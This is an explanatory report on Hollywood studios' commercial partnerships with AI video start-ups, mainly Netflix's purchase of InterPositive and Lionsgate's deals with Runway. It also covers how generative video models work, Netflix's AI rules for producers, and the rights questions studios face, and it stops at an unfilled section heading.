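# Hollywood studios' partnerships with AI start-ups

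## How Hollywood moved from caution to partnership

Hollywood film and television companies have made several kinds of commercial agreements with AI start-ups. Some have bought a start-up or taken shares in one. Others have let an AI company train its software on their films or use their characters. The first large agreement dates from September 2024, and most of the others have come since December 2025.

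On 22 July 2026, Agence France-Presse (AFP) reported that Hollywood was growing less wary of AI, in an article published in Digital Journal as *A once wary Hollywood slowly warms to AI* (2026). In March of that year, Netflix bought InterPositive, a company with fewer than 20 employees that the actor and director Ben Affleck co-founded in 2022, for $587 million. In June, Lionsgate took a stake in Runway, a leading maker of AI video, and days later Google invested in the independent studio A24. Netflix's co-chief executive, Ted Sarandos, said in mid-July that roughly 300 of the company's titles had used generative AI, mostly after filming. AFP noted that Hollywood insisted throughout that the creative process itself would not change.

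AFP also wrote that the five old studios, Disney, Universal, Warner Bros., Paramount and Sony, had officially stayed on the sidelines. That was doubtful for Disney even in July, because it had signed a three-year agreement with OpenAI the previous December, though the deal collapsed when OpenAI closed its video service, Sora. The description is now out of date, since Disney announced a multi-year partnership with the software company Adobe on 9 November 2026 (Manfredi, 2026, *Disney, Adobe Launch Strategic Partnership to Advance AI-Powered Storytelling*). *Skydance Bets On AI To Help Reduce Its $87 Billion Debt Burden* (Lang, 2026) reports that David Ellison, whose company Skydance owns both Paramount and Warner Bros., plans to cut $6 billion in annual costs and promises that AI will make film production faster and cheaper without replacing artists.

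### Who the parties are and what they want

The five major studios pay for films, own the rights and distribute them. Two of the five now have the same owner, because Paramount completed its $110 billion purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery on 6 October 2026 and renamed the merged company Skydance, as CBS News reported in *Paramount closes $110 billion deal to acquire Warner Bros. Discovery, creating Skydance*. The big streamers, Netflix and Amazon, produce for their own subscription services. They also belong to the majors' lobbying group, the Motion Picture Association (MPA), according to the trade outlet IBC. Lionsgate, which makes the *John Wick* and *Hunger Games* films, and A24, the studio behind *Marty Supreme* and *Backrooms*, are smaller and are not members.

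Among the technology companies, Runway and its rival Luma are start-ups known for video generation. Google, OpenAI, Adobe and ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, are far bigger and offer video generation as one of many products.

Film companies own stories and know how to tell them, but few have the engineers or the computers to build an AI model. They mostly want to make films for less. When Lionsgate first signed with Runway, it spoke of finding more cost-efficient ways to create content, according to StreamTV Insider's *Lionsgate inks deal with genAI startup Runway*. But Runway's co-chief executive, Cristóbal Valenzuela, said in a statement that IBC published that the studios most serious about AI see it as "a creative resource, not a cost-cutting tool". Runway supplies AI to studios, and his claim is hard to reconcile with Ellison's $6 billion. Even at Skydance, though, the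 early savings may have little to do with film sets. Barmack (2026), in *David Ellison's AI Plan*, expects the company to start using AI in the back office because of its debt.

AI companies want things that are hard to get with money alone, including footage they may lawfully train on and characters that people already love. Lionsgate's library of more than 20,000 films and programmes contains a large amount of such footage. Grous, of the investment firm ARK Invest, told Fortune (2025) that the market for film and television libraries from before AI resembles the one for old music catalogues, in which buyers have paid huge sums for the songs of Bob Dylan and Bruce Springsteen.

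However, these partnerships do not always give the AI company training data. Google invested about $75 million in A24, its first stake in a film studio, as Knapp (2026) reported in *Google Invests $75 Million in A24 for New AI Partnership*. According to Ocula's *What Does AI Creep Mean for Hollywood?*, Google gets no access to A24's library for training. Instead, working film-makers will test and build tools with researchers from Google's DeepMind laboratory, IBC reported. Their experience could be very valuable to Google, whose engineers have not had to edit films themselves.

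The start-ups that studios work with are also looking at markets beyond film. Runway has opened a research centre in Paris and is moving towards "world models", which simulate how an environment behaves and could be used in robotics and video games. Its other chief executive set out the plan in Journal du Net's *Anastasis Germanidis (Runway) : "Les modèles de Runway seront extrêmement utiles en robotique"* (2026).

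Studios also talk to AI companies to stop them from copying their work. In February 2026 the MPA sent ByteDance a cease-and-desist letter after a fake video showed Tom Cruise fighting Brad Pitt. On 17 August the two sides signed a memorandum of understanding on ByteDance's video model Seedance and its image model Seedream. Knapp (2026) noted in *MPA and ByteDance Introduce AI Guardrails to Protect Intellectual Property on TikTok* that they gave few specifics. The Reuters story *China's ByteDance signs AI copyright pact with Hollywood trade group* (Business Standard, 2026) describes stronger copyright safeguards but mentions no licence.

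### How a film gets made, and where AI comes in

A film begins in development, when producers acquire or commission a script, look for a director and stars, and try to persuade somebody to pay for it. Pictures help them make their case, and AI produces pictures quickly. Disney will use Adobe's tools to explore concepts, among other things, according to *Adobe & Disney strike multi-year AI creative alliance* (Sugue, 2026). Ellison has said that AI can test 15 to 20 versions of a film.

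Once a film is funded, pre-production starts, which includes casting, budgeting, choosing locations and designing sets. Artists draw storyboards, which show the film shot by shot. For complicated sequences they also make a pre-visualisation, a set of rough moving images that lets the director plan camera positions before the expensive shoot begins. Lionsgate uses Runway's tools for both jobs. These are easy places to start using AI because the audience never sees the results, so a badly drawn hand in a storyboard does no harm.

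AI came late to production, the filming stage, when the most people are usually on the payroll at once. In April 2026 the production company Wonder Project and Luma launched a joint venture, Innovative Dreams, that films actors without a green screen and surrounds them with an AI-generated world. AFP reported that the backdrop can be ready minutes after a take, so the director can review it and shoot again while everyone is still there.

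The next stage is post-production, which covers editing, visual effects, colour and sound. Most of Netflix's use of generative AI falls here, and InterPositive's software works mainly on footage that a crew has already shot. Final-frame use, which the industry argues about most, also happens at this stage. It means that AI-generated images appear in the finished film, not only in its planning. Lionsgate also uses Runway's tools for final frames.

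AI spread with much less fuss through distribution, which includes trailers, subtitles, advertising and the streaming service itself. In 2024, Warner Bros. Discovery used a Google system to cut the time it needed to caption unscripted programmes by nearly 80 percent, according to *AI in Hollywood* (2026), a survey of the studios by the fan site Netflix Junkie. Peacock, the streaming service owned by Universal's parent company, has given viewers an AI avatar of the television host Andy Cohen, as Axios reported in *Hollywood reframes AI as infrastructure, not replacement* (2026).

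### How a generative video model produces a shot

A generative video model is an AI system that produces or alters moving images from text, pictures or existing footage. Most current models use a method called diffusion. Developers first collect an enormous number of video clips and pair each with a written description. Five seconds of high-definition film at 24 frames a second contains about 250 million pixels, which is too much data to process directly, so a separate program compresses every clip into a much smaller grid of numbers.

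To train the model, software adds random noise to each compressed clip, anywhere from a slight grain to complete static. The model then estimates the noise, using the noisy clip and its description. The software squares the difference between the estimate and the actual noise, then adjusts the model's parameters, often billions of internal numbers, to reduce this error. After many rounds, the parameters amount to a detailed statistical record of how things look and move, down to the way a coat swings when its wearer turns.

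To make a new shot, a user types a description and the program starts with static. The model estimates the noise and the program subtracts part of it, often repeating this dozens of times, until the noise is gone. A decoder then turns the resulting numbers into frames. Many models process all the frames of a clip together, which helps keep the motion steady. The user can also supply a photograph, a sketch or real footage, which controls the result much more closely than words do. For example, a director who wants a particular street at dusk will get a closer match by supplying a photograph of it than by describing it.

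Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of material, such as one studio's films. It uses the same procedure as the original training, but the parameters start from useful values instead of random ones. A studio could fine-tune a model on a single animated series and get new images with the same faces, palette and linework, without paying to repeat the general training on things like how water moves. It would still need somebody else's general model to start from, because even a large film library is small compared with the footage used to train one.

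Several of the deals center on custom models. Under the 2024 agreement between Lionsgate and Runway, Lionsgate alone supplied the data and was, for the time being, the only user of the resulting model, according to Fortune (2024). Adobe will train models for Disney on the attributes of its characters, settings and visual styles. Disney's theme-park designers already have one that turns hand-drawn sketches into images, Manfredi reported.

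### Why early output failed, and what the models do now

Early systems produced six-fingered hands and mouths that did not move correctly, mostly because of how they generated images. Diffusion models learn what hands look like from the statistics of many pictures, without a rule that a hand has five fingers. Fingers in those pictures overlap, bend, or disappear behind objects, and the thing next to a finger is very often another finger, so the models sometimes added an extra one. Mouths moved incorrectly because most early models made silent video, and editors added the speech afterwards with nothing to match the lips to the words.

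Characters also changed between shots, a third fault that mattered more to film-makers than to people making single clips. The model generated each shot from new random static and a line of text, with no record of earlier shots, so "a woman in a red coat" could be a different woman each time. Viewers might forgive an odd hand, but a scene fails when its heroine's face changes after a cut.

Developers have since trained larger models on more footage and worked on these faults one at a time. Google's Veo 3, released in May 2025, generates speech and sound with the picture. Runway's Gen-4, released that March, accepts reference images so a character or place can stay the same between shots.

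The models of late 2026 can produce realistic, speaking people from a sentence or a photograph, keep them recognisable over a sequence, and generate a convincing setting around a filmed actor. AFP judged that recent advertisements and short films, including some with human characters, had crossed a threshold. Features have begun to appear too. The Tribeca festival scheduled the premiere of *Dreams of Violets*, billed as the first fully AI-generated feature, for 2026. Runway said in May that the technology could now "become invisible" in many cases if the story was strong enough. Runway sells the technology, so its customers' use of it is better evidence. Netflix now uses generative AI for what Sarandos called "really complicated shots and sequences", though AFP's impression was that the company still uses it mainly for peripheral tasks, from early concept pictures to colour-grading.

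### From the strikes to the deals

Hollywood was defensive at first. The Writers Guild of America went on strike on 2 May 2023, and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA followed on 14 July, both in dispute with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which bargains for the studios and streamers. Pay from streaming was a major issue, but AI also became central because actors feared becoming little more than raw material for AI systems. The writers' strike ended on 27 September and the actors' on 9 November. Neither settlement banned AI, but the actors won rules on consent and payment for digital replicas (computer-made copies of a performer's voice or appearance), and the writers' contract barred companies from treating AI as a writer. The unions negotiated again in 2026.

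Lionsgate signed with Runway ten months after the actors went back to work. Few others followed quickly. In 2025 Mike Mosallam, chief operating officer of the production company Shadowbox Studios, told *Variety* that everybody was "still wrapping their head around it". By March 2026 Axios described an industry that had moved from resistance to experimentation and then to selective adoption. AFP dates the real rush to the same month, when Netflix bought InterPositive.

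The deals since 2024 take several forms. A film company that buys a start-up gets its software and staff, and can keep both from competitors. A film company that takes an equity stake owns only a share, and the start-up continues to sell to everyone else. Lionsgate's equity stake in Runway came with a plan for AI-generated short films based on existing franchises, as Chitwood (2026) reported in *Lionsgate Takes Equity Stake in Runway, Will Mine IP for AI-Generated Shorts*. A joint venture is a new business that the partners run together. In the table below, "investment" means money that a technology company puts into film-making.

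A licence grants permission without transferring ownership. A training licence lets an AI company train a model on copyrighted works, while a character licence lets its service generate images of another company's characters. Some deals combine a licence with other arrangements. Disney's agreement with OpenAI included a licence for more than 200 characters and a $1 billion equity investment by Disney, according to The Playlist's *Disney Bets $1 Billion On OpenAI's Sora*. Disney's alliance with Adobe is largely a deal to supply tools, but it is grouped with the licences because Adobe trains models on Disney material. The ByteDance memorandum fits none of the usual forms, so it has its own row in the table.

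| Form | Date | Parties | Main terms | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | March 2026 | Netflix and InterPositive | Netflix buys the company for $587 million | The Standard |
| Equity stake | 2025 | Fox Entertainment and Holywater | Fox takes a stake in a platform for short vertical dramas | Netflix Junkie |
| Equity stake | 11 June 2026 | Lionsgate and Runway | Stake of undisclosed size; short films from Lionsgate franchises | Chitwood |
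| Joint venture | April 2026 | Wonder Project and Luma | Innovative Dreams, which puts filmed actors in AI-generated settings | The Standard |
| Investment | May 2026 | Amazon MGM Studios and Amazon Web Services | Multi-million-dollar fund for creators who use generative AI | Netflix Junkie |
| Investment | 22 June 2026 | Google and A24 | About $75 million, tied to joint research with DeepMind | Knapp |
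| Licence | September 2024 | Lionsgate and Runway | Runway trains a custom model on Lionsgate's library | StreamTV Insider |
| Licence | December 2025 | Disney and OpenAI | Three-year character licence plus $1 billion investment; later collapsed | The Playlist |
| Licence | 9 November 2026 | Disney and Adobe | Multi-year supply of tools and custom models of Disney properties | Manfredi |
| Safeguards only | 17 August 2026 | MPA and ByteDance | Memorandum on copyright protection in Seedance and Seedream | Business Standard |

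## Netflix's purchase of InterPositive and its use of AI

Netflix announced on 5 March 2026 that it had bought InterPositive. Ben Affleck, the start-up's chief executive, became a senior adviser to Netflix, and his whole team joined the company. InterPositive's tools alter existing footage, so directors still have to hire actors and shoot scenes. Netflix was using other generative AI well before the purchase, and its published figures on speed and cost cover that wider use. By July it had given no separate results for InterPositive.

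### How InterPositive built its first model

Affleck described InterPositive's origins in Netflix's official announcement, *Innovation for Filmmaking, By Filmmakers*. In 2022, as AI was arriving in film production, he thought the early models badly handled things that cinematographers deal with every day, such as lens distortion and the way light shifts across a scene. He gathered a small team of engineers, researchers and artists, who began by shooting their own training footage on a controlled soundstage set up like a full production. They wanted the system to work with the vocabulary that directors and cinematographers already use.

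A soundstage is useful for this because a crew there can change one thing at a time. Suppose an actor crosses a kitchen set and sits down. The crew can film the move with light coming through the window, film it again with the light off, then switch to a wider lens, recording every setting. A model trained on those takes can learn how each change affects the picture. Footage from the internet rarely includes such matched takes or a record of the lens used. The kitchen scene is hypothetical, since Affleck's statement does not list the shots his team filmed.

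The vocabulary of the training captions also matters. General video models train on captions that usually describe the subject, such as "a man sits at a table." A cinematographer is more likely to ask for softer light from the left or a slower camera move. A model can follow such a request reliably only if the captions on its training clips used similar words.

Affleck said the team trained its first model to understand "visual logic and editorial consistency". This probably means an altered shot has to fit with the shots on either side of it. The shadows should fall the same way after a cut, and a half-full glass should stay half full. The team also built in restraints meant to leave creative decisions with the artists, though Affleck did not say how they work.

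### What an editor can change

Affleck said the model deals with missing shots, background replacements and incorrect lighting. Bloomberg's *Netflix Acquires Ben Affleck-Founded AI Moviemaking Business* (2026) also lists colour adjustment, visual effects and reframing shots. It describes a post-production tool that "learns as it goes" and that nobody would use to create a film from scratch.

Affleck did not describe the engineering in his statement, but other current tools do the same jobs using a well-understood method. They start from the filmed frames instead of pure static. The program adds noise only to the part of the picture that should change, or adds a moderate amount to the whole picture. The model then removes the noise according to the editor's instructions. Any part without added noise stays as the camera recorded it.

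The jobs differ greatly in how much the model has to invent. Changing colours requires the least invention, because every object is already in the frame and only its shade changes. Colourists have done this on computers for decades. Reframing is harder. If an editor crops a wide shot into a close-up, the enlarged picture looks soft and the model has to supply fine detail. If the editor wants a wider view, the model has to invent whatever lay outside the frame.

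To correct the lighting, a model has to work out the shape of everything in the picture, because a lamp on the left throws a different shadow across a nose than a lamp on the right. To replace a background, the software must separate the actor from the old one, down to loose strands of hair, and make the new one move correctly when the camera moves. The light on the actor should also match the new background. A grey, evenly lit face in front of a sunset looks wrong even to viewers who cannot say why.

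Creating a missing shot requires the most invention. Suppose a director is editing a scene in which a couple quarrel over a letter, and notices that nobody filmed the letter. Traditionally, the director could cut around the gap or pay to bring back a crew and rebuild part of the set. A model can instead generate the close-up, using the rest of the scene as a guide to the table, the light and the style of photography. Affleck seems to have had this kind of work in mind when he described the tools' benefits. Michigan Public's *Netflix acquires Ben Affleck's AI company* (2026) reported him saying that they remove "logistical, difficult, technical stuff" that gets in the way of film-making.

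A model generating the same quarrel from a text prompt would determine the faces, the kitchen, the timing of each line and the camera position, except for any details in the prompt. A second attempt could change all of these elements. With InterPositive, the actors' timing and the director's choice of angle are already in the footage, and the editor can compare each result with the original. However, the production still pays for the shoot, so InterPositive can save money on reshoots and effects but does much less to reduce the cost of actors, sets and crews.

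InterPositive's film-making tools overlap with generative video models, since both produce images that no camera recorded, such as a replaced background or a missing shot. They differ in how much filmed material the model has to work from. No Film School's *Netflix Acquires Ben Affleck-Backed Startup* made a sharper distinction, taking the announcement to mean that InterPositive makes film-making tools and not generative video models.

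Affleck said that the models focus on film-making techniques "rather than performances". The software can easily stay within that limit when the missing shot shows an object, such as a letter. If the missing shot is a character's reaction to the letter, the software would have to generate a performance, and the actors' union has rules on consent for that.

### What InterPositive trained it on

Affleck said that InterPositive filmed and owns a dataset, and that the work led to "deliberately smaller datasets and models". Owning the dataset is a considerable advantage when AI companies face lawsuits over the films in their training data. But Affleck did not claim that the model was trained only on this dataset.

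A small team can film enough on a soundstage to teach a model about lenses and lighting, but probably not about smoke, crowds and the streets of Mumbai. Companies usually solve this by fine-tuning someone else's general model. If InterPositive did so, its own footage would raise no copyright concerns, but the general model's training data might. If it trained its model from scratch, the model probably has a narrower range, which may be adequate for tasks such as fixing the light on a face.

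The film being edited may be another source. Bloomberg's remark that the software learns as it goes suggests it adapts to each production's material. This would make technical sense, because the best guide to how a set looks is several hours of footage of it.

Netflix could now provide InterPositive with far more data. On Netflix's earnings call in April, Ted Sarandos spoke of its "significant and unique data assets", according to S&P Global Market Intelligence's *Netflix, Inc. FQ1 2026 Earnings Call Transcripts* (2026). His co-chief executive, Greg Peters, said that the scale and uniqueness of its data help Netflix decide where to develop its own AI. Neither said that Netflix would train InterPositive's models on its films and series. If it does, Affleck's description of small datasets from a soundstage will no longer be accurate.

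### The price

Netflix did not disclose the terms when it announced the purchase in March. Six days later, Bloomberg's *Netflix to Pay as Much as $600 Million for Ben Affleck’s AI Firm* (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the deal, that Netflix had paid a smaller amount in cash and that InterPositive's owners would earn more if the company met performance targets. The figure of $587 million emerged in July.

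It is unclear how much of the deal the $587 million covers. If it is the cash alone, the targets could add only about $13 million, or 2 percent, which seems too little to motivate anybody. More likely it includes an estimate of the later payments, since under American accounting rules a buyer normally counts their expected value as part of the purchase price. Netflix would then pay less than $587 million if InterPositive missed its targets, which remain private.

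Either way, the price is very high for such a small company. *Netflix acquires Affleck's InterPositive* (Roseveare, 2026) put the team at 16 people, which makes the price about $37 million per employee. Bloomberg's estimate of about a dozen staff would raise that to $49 million. Even with 19 employees, the most that "fewer than 20" allows, it would be over $30 million.

Netflix bought InterPositive just after losing the bidding for Warner Bros., but it had evidently planned to buy both. Spencer Neumann, the chief financial officer, said on the April call that Netflix had already included InterPositive in its January forecast, as part of a $275 million allowance for acquisition-related costs. The allowance also covered the Warner Bros. bid, which was still active at that point.

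### What Netflix was buying

The training footage alone cannot explain the $587 million price. Netflix runs film sets worldwide and could shoot a very large soundstage dataset for a fraction of that amount. It could also hire 16 good engineers for much less, even at the salaries AI companies now pay.

Netflix would have needed time to develop similar technology itself, because InterPositive had been working on its technology since 2022, a long time in this field. Sarandos said in April that the purchase would accelerate Netflix's work on generative AI because InterPositive had built its technology specifically for film-makers. General video models have improved so fast since 2022 that part of InterPositive's lead may not last.

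Affleck himself is probably a large part of the value. Directors with a choice of studios do not have to like the tools Netflix offers, but they may listen to somebody who has directed films and won Academy Awards. In April, a month after the purchase, Sarandos said that creators who had spent time with the tools were showing a good deal of interest. That is encouraging for Netflix, although he gave no number of productions and had good reason to sound pleased.

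Ownership also gives Netflix control over its unreleased footage. A production that sends scenes to an outside AI company has to trust that the company will not leak them or train on them. With its own software, Netflix can keep that footage in-house, and it can also withhold the software from competitors. Affleck wrote that he looked forward to giving "the broader creative community" access to the tools, but he did not say whether this includes people making films for rival studios such as Disney.

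The sum looks less strange as a share of Netflix's content budget, about 3 percent of roughly $20 billion a year. If the tools saved Netflix 1 percent of that budget, or $200 million a year, they would cover their purchase price in about three years. This estimate leaves out the cost of running the tools and assumes that productions use them widely. The software might save that much across hundreds of films, though its sixteen-person team could not do so by working on one.

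### From one collapsing building to 300 titles

In July 2025 Sarandos told investors that a single shot in *El Eternauta*, an Argentine science-fiction series, was the first final footage made with generative AI to appear in a Netflix original series or film. The shot shows a building collapsing in Buenos Aires. Eyeline, Netflix's visual-effects company, worked on it with the series' creators. Sarandos said they finished it ten times faster than they could have with conventional effects, which would have been too expensive for the series' budget.

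In its October 2025 letter to shareholders, Netflix (2025) gave two more examples. The makers of *Happy Gilmore 2* used generative AI to help make characters look younger in a flashback. The producers of *Billionaires' Bunker*, a Spanish drama, used it before filming to try out costumes and sets. By then, Netflix's examples of AI use included both on-screen effects and preparatory work that viewers did not see.

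In its letter of 16 July 2026, Netflix (2026) wrote that productions had used "GenAI workflows" in roughly 300 titles that year. The figure covered every stage from concept and pre-visualisation to post-production and delivery, and Netflix set no minimum amount of use. A drama whose designer generated a few costume images could apparently count as one title, and so could a series with long AI-generated battle scenes. Netflix did not say what share of the work was in post-production, or how many titles it had in production altogether, so nobody outside the company can tell whether 300 is most of them or a modest share.

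According to Sarandos, *El Eternauta* was the first full-scale Netflix series or film with AI-generated footage on screen. Many of the 300 titles may have no such footage, so it would be wrong to say that Netflix went from one title to 300 in a year. Even so, generative AI has become routine at Netflix, since hundreds of separate productions, with different directors and crews, have used it in some way.

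The examples in the July letter are more informative than the total. Netflix said that *Glory* (India), *Brasil 70: A Saga do Tri* (Brazil) and *The American Experiment* (United States) had used generative AI for complex sequences such as larger crowds, historical battles and wide shots that show where a story takes place. These have always been expensive, because somebody has to hire and dress many extras or build the crowd on a computer. *Brasil 70*, about Brazil's 1970 World Cup team, needs full stadiums. None of the examples is a conversation between two people, which still costs little to film and is hard to fake well.

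### Seventeen minutes of "The American Experiment"

Netflix has given precise figures for one of these titles, *The American Experiment*, a five-episode documentary series featuring the actor Martin Sheen (Gerut, 2026, *Netflix used AI to produce 17 minutes of a documentary*). On Netflix's July earnings call, Sarandos said that the series contains 17 minutes of "AI-enhanced footage", which its makers produced twice as fast as, and at half the cost of, "previous options" (Netflix, 2026). If the episodes run for about an hour each, this is roughly 6 percent of the series.

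Sarandos gave no dollar amount and did not explain what the previous options were, so the saving could be half the cost of a conventional computer-generated battle or half the cost of a battle with horses and extras. "Enhanced" is also vague, since it could describe a scene that software created almost entirely or a filmed crowd with some people added at the back.

In the same answer, Sarandos said the technology let the series expand in ways that would not have been feasible before. If so, the makers would otherwise have left out many of those 17 minutes rather than pay full price for them. If a battle scene costs $2 million by the old method and $1 million with AI, a producer who had planned to film it anyway saves $1 million, but one who had planned to do without it spends $1 million more and gets a better series. Sarandos said many productions would otherwise have dropped key shots for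 lack of money or time.

Sarandos expected Netflix's content expenses to rise by about 10 percent in 2026, compared with an average of 8 percent a year over the previous five years. When an analyst asked whether InterPositive might reduce the $20 billion budget, he said that Netflix would probably put any savings into more programmes. A company with large debts might choose differently. Reinvesting the savings also makes it harder to predict how cheaper shots will affect employment, because each shot needs fewer hours of work but there may be more shots.

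Netflix claimed that AI made a shot of a collapsing building in *El Eternauta* ten times faster to produce, but a year later it claimed only a doubling of speed for seventeen minutes of footage. A company introducing a new method naturally picks a shot that suits it, as a collapsing building does, so the lower figure does not mean that the technology got worse. Seventeen minutes include both easy and awkward shots, and the time people spend rejecting bad results. The later figure is probably a better guide to what other productions can expect, although both figures come from Netflix and neither has a breakdown.

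It is also unlikely to result from the InterPositive deal. Sarandos gave the figure when asked what Netflix had learned from the purchase, but he began by saying that it was early days for InterPositive and that Netflix had other tools, including Eyeline's. He did not say which tools the documentary had used. Netflix had owned InterPositive for only four months, and a five-part historical series normally takes much longer to make.

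### The rules for producers

In August 2025, a month after the news about *El Eternauta*, Netflix published guidance on generative AI for the companies that make its programmes. They must tell their contact at Netflix about any use they plan. That may be enough if five conditions hold:

- The output does not copy recognisable features of material that the production does not own.
- The tool does not store the production's material, reuse it or train on it.
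- The tool runs in a secure business environment where possible.
- The generated material is temporary and will not be in the finished programme.
- The AI does not replace or create a performance, or do work that a union contract covers, without consent.

If a producer cannot confirm all five, Netflix must review the plan first and may require written approval. It wants to review AI-generated main characters, digital replicas of performers and invented footage that viewers could take for a real event especially closely. Forrester's *Netflix Q3 2025 Earnings* likewise describes a system in which producers assess risks and flag AI elements early.

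The fourth condition separates planning from use in the finished film. A designer can generate rough pictures of a spaceship after little more than an email, but a spaceship in the finished film needs a proper review, because changing it late is expensive and Netflix has to deal with any legal problem with the image once the film is out. The second condition rules out many cheap consumer tools, whose makers keep what people upload, and gives Netflix another reason to own a company like InterPositive.

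The duty to report every use of AI may also explain Netflix's figure of 300. If Netflix counted the reports from its productions, the figure includes small uses as well as large ones.

Documentaries are the hardest case for using AI. In 2024 viewers accused Netflix's true-crime film *What Jennifer Did* of presenting AI-altered images as real photographs of its subject. Its executive producer replied that the pictures of her were genuine and that the makers had changed the backgrounds to protect a source. A historical series can quite safely use AI to show a battle from before the invention of film, because few people will mistake it for real footage. Generated footage of a 1968 riot would be much riskier, because real film of such riots exists and looks similar.

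### Animation

On the July call, Sarandos listed an "animation lab" with Eyeline and InterPositive among the Netflix groups working on generative AI. He did not name a film or series from the lab or give a date for one. InterPositive's method would be hard to apply to animation because an animated film has no camera footage to correct. The lab would more likely use models that turn drawings into finished images or fill in the movement between two poses.

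In January 2023, Netflix's Japanese branch released *The Dog & the Boy*, a three-minute short with AI-generated backgrounds, and said it was an experiment to help an understaffed animation industry. Many artists were furious, partly because the credits listed the background designer as "AI (+Human)". The short came out more than two years before *El Eternauta*, so that show's AI-generated building collapse was a first only among Netflix's full-scale series and films.

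The company has good commercial reasons to try again. Peters said on the same call that animated series and other children's and family television take about 5 percent of Netflix's content spending and should bring in 8 percent of viewing hours. Animation is also slow because artists have to create everything in every frame, so a tool that removed even part of that work could save months. But Netflix's biggest animated successes, such as *KPop Demon Hunters*, owe a great deal to a distinctive look. General models produce familiar styles well but have much more trouble keeping a new one consistent for 90 minutes.

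### The October results

On 11 October 2026, The A.V. Club's *You've already ingested AI-generated content, boasts Netflix exec* quoted a company executive who still put the number of productions using AI at about 300. The executive was probably repeating the old figure, since Netflix had said in July that its use of AI was growing quickly.

*Netflix Warns of Disappointing Q4 Revenue As Growth Questions Remain* (Manfredi, 2026) reported that a few days later Netflix laid off 6 percent of its workforce and dismissed its chief content officer, Bela Bajaria, and its head of film, Dan Lin. About 1,000 people lost their jobs. According to Stout, in *Netflix content shake-up and Q3 2026 results*, Sarandos and Peters linked the change of leadership to weak viewing in the United States, not to AI. Bajaria had welcomed InterPositive in March on behalf of Netflix's commissioning staff. Her successor,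 Peter Rice, used to run Disney's television business, and Sarandos praised his ability to deliver both quality and volume.

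## Lionsgate's film library, custom model and stake in Runway

Lionsgate had no AI model of its own in September 2024, when it agreed to let Runway train a custom model on its library, which now exceeds 20,000 films and programmes. The model proved much less useful than Lionsgate's vice chairman, Michael Burns, had suggested it would be. In June 2026, Lionsgate became a part-owner of Runway.

### What Runway agreed to build

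Lionsgate and Runway announced their first agreement on 18 September 2024. Meyer (2024) reported in *AI video startup Runway scores a first-of-its-kind deal* that Runway would fine-tune one of its video models on Lionsgate productions, including the *Twilight* films. According to *Hollywood Embraces Video Generation*, Lionsgate planned to use the fine-tuned model for storyboards and visualisation before filming, and for editing and special effects afterwards. The companies did not disclose the financial terms.

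*What Lionsgate's Partnership Deal With Runway Means*, from Variety's analysis service VIP+, called the deal a partnership and not a data licence. Lionsgate gave Runway access to some of its archive for a custom model, which the two companies would manage jointly and only Lionsgate and its film-makers could use. The deal did include a training licence, but only for that model, so Runway could not use Lionsgate's films to train Gen-3, the general model it sold to other customers.

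Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, thought that Runway had gained more. Its *Runway Secures Studio Data Access* presents the library as an advantage over Luma, which had no comparable footage. If VIP+ described the terms correctly, that advantage is fairly small, because Runway cannot sell the resulting model to anyone else, although its engineers keep the experience of building it.

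### What a custom model can add

An artist preparing storyboards for a new *John Wick* film might want an image of the hero in the lobby of the Continental, the assassins' hotel. A general model would probably produce a generic hotel lobby and a man in a dark suit, though it might produce a rough likeness from trailers on the internet if its developer had not blocked the name. A model fine-tuned on the earlier films could produce that lobby with the right lighting, because its training clips linked the name to the pictures. It would also learn features that are hard to describe in a prompt, such as how the camera moves during a fight.

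Part of this advantage disappeared six months after the deal, when Gen-4 came out and an artist could get a similar lobby by supplying a few stills as reference images. A custom model is still more convenient when a production needs hundreds of pictures in one style, because nobody has to choose references for each one.

Custom models may work best when they cover something much smaller than a whole studio. Jonathan Yunger runs Arcana Labs, whose platform combines AI tools from several companies. In September 2025, TheWrap's *What Happened to Lionsgate’s Splashy Plan to Make AI Movies With Runway?* reported his view that AI was most effective for tweaking backgrounds and building custom models of specific sets.

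### How much footage is enough

TheWrap's main finding was that Lionsgate did not have enough footage. "The Lionsgate catalog is too small to create a model," a person familiar with the project said, adding that Disney's was also too small. The Decoder's *Even Disney reportedly lacks enough data* said this challenged a common industry belief that a big studio could train a leading video model on its own films.

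Arithmetic supports the source. If the average title runs for 90 minutes, Lionsgate's 20,000 titles contain 30,000 hours of footage. YouTube has said that its users upload more than 500 hours of video a minute, or more than 30,000 hours every hour. Long television series would raise Lionsgate's total, but even ten times as much footage would be less than YouTube receives in ten hours. Google used YouTube's archive for its Veo 3 model, but an expert told TheWrap in 2025 that Veo still had trouble with lips and muscles.

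However, Runway was only fine-tuning an existing model, and Lionsgate's library is very large for that purpose. A few dozen or a few hundred examples are routinely enough to capture one character or style. The complaint that the library was too small makes more sense if it refers to what Lionsgate hoped to do with the model. Fine-tuning changes the look of a model's output much more than it extends the model's abilities. In 2024 Runway's software made clips of up to ten seconds, and a version fine-tuned on Lionsgate's films would have had the same limit.

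Finished films are also difficult training material. Their shots often last only a few seconds, so they contain few long, continuous actions. The films in a library also differ in look, and a model trained on all of them at once would blend the look of horror films with that of teenage romances. A model trained on a single franchise has less material, and if the training goes on too long, it starts to copy actual shots and gets worse at everything else.

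### Rights that a studio lacks in its own films

A studio that owns a film can usually copy it, show it and sell it, but other people, most obviously actors, may have rights in what appears in it. Many American states give people control over commercial use of their face and voice, and an actor who agreed to appear in one film has not necessarily agreed to appear in an AI-generated one. It is less clear whether a studio needs an actor's consent to train a model on the film. Ray Seilie, an entertainment lawyer, told TheWrap that these rights get "very thorny" now that software can make an actor say things they never said.

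Studios usually license a song for a particular film, and the composition and the recording often have different owners. Engineers can avoid this rights problem by removing the soundtrack if they are training a model to make silent video, but not if they want it to generate sound as well, as newer models do.

*The Hunger Games* and *Twilight* raise another difficulty because both began as novels. A company that adapts a novel normally buys a list of specific rights, which may include sequels or a television series. Companies bought the rights to these two in the 2000s, when nobody was thinking about AI-generated shorts. Whether those rights cover such shorts depends on the wording of private contracts.

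Lionsgate may not own every title in its library. On its August 2026 earnings call, Kevin Beggs, the head of its television group, counted 20 series with more than 100 episodes that the company either owns or distributes. Lionsgate also shares the profits from *Michael*, its hit film about Michael Jackson, with the singer's estate and the film-makers, and Universal shares the film's costs and returns in most other countries.

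Seilie expected cautious studio lawyers to ask for permission first. Doing so for thousands of titles is slow, so the part of the library that Lionsgate can safely use for AI is probably much smaller than the whole. This may be why VIP+ wrote that Runway had access to only some of the library.

### A feature film in three hours

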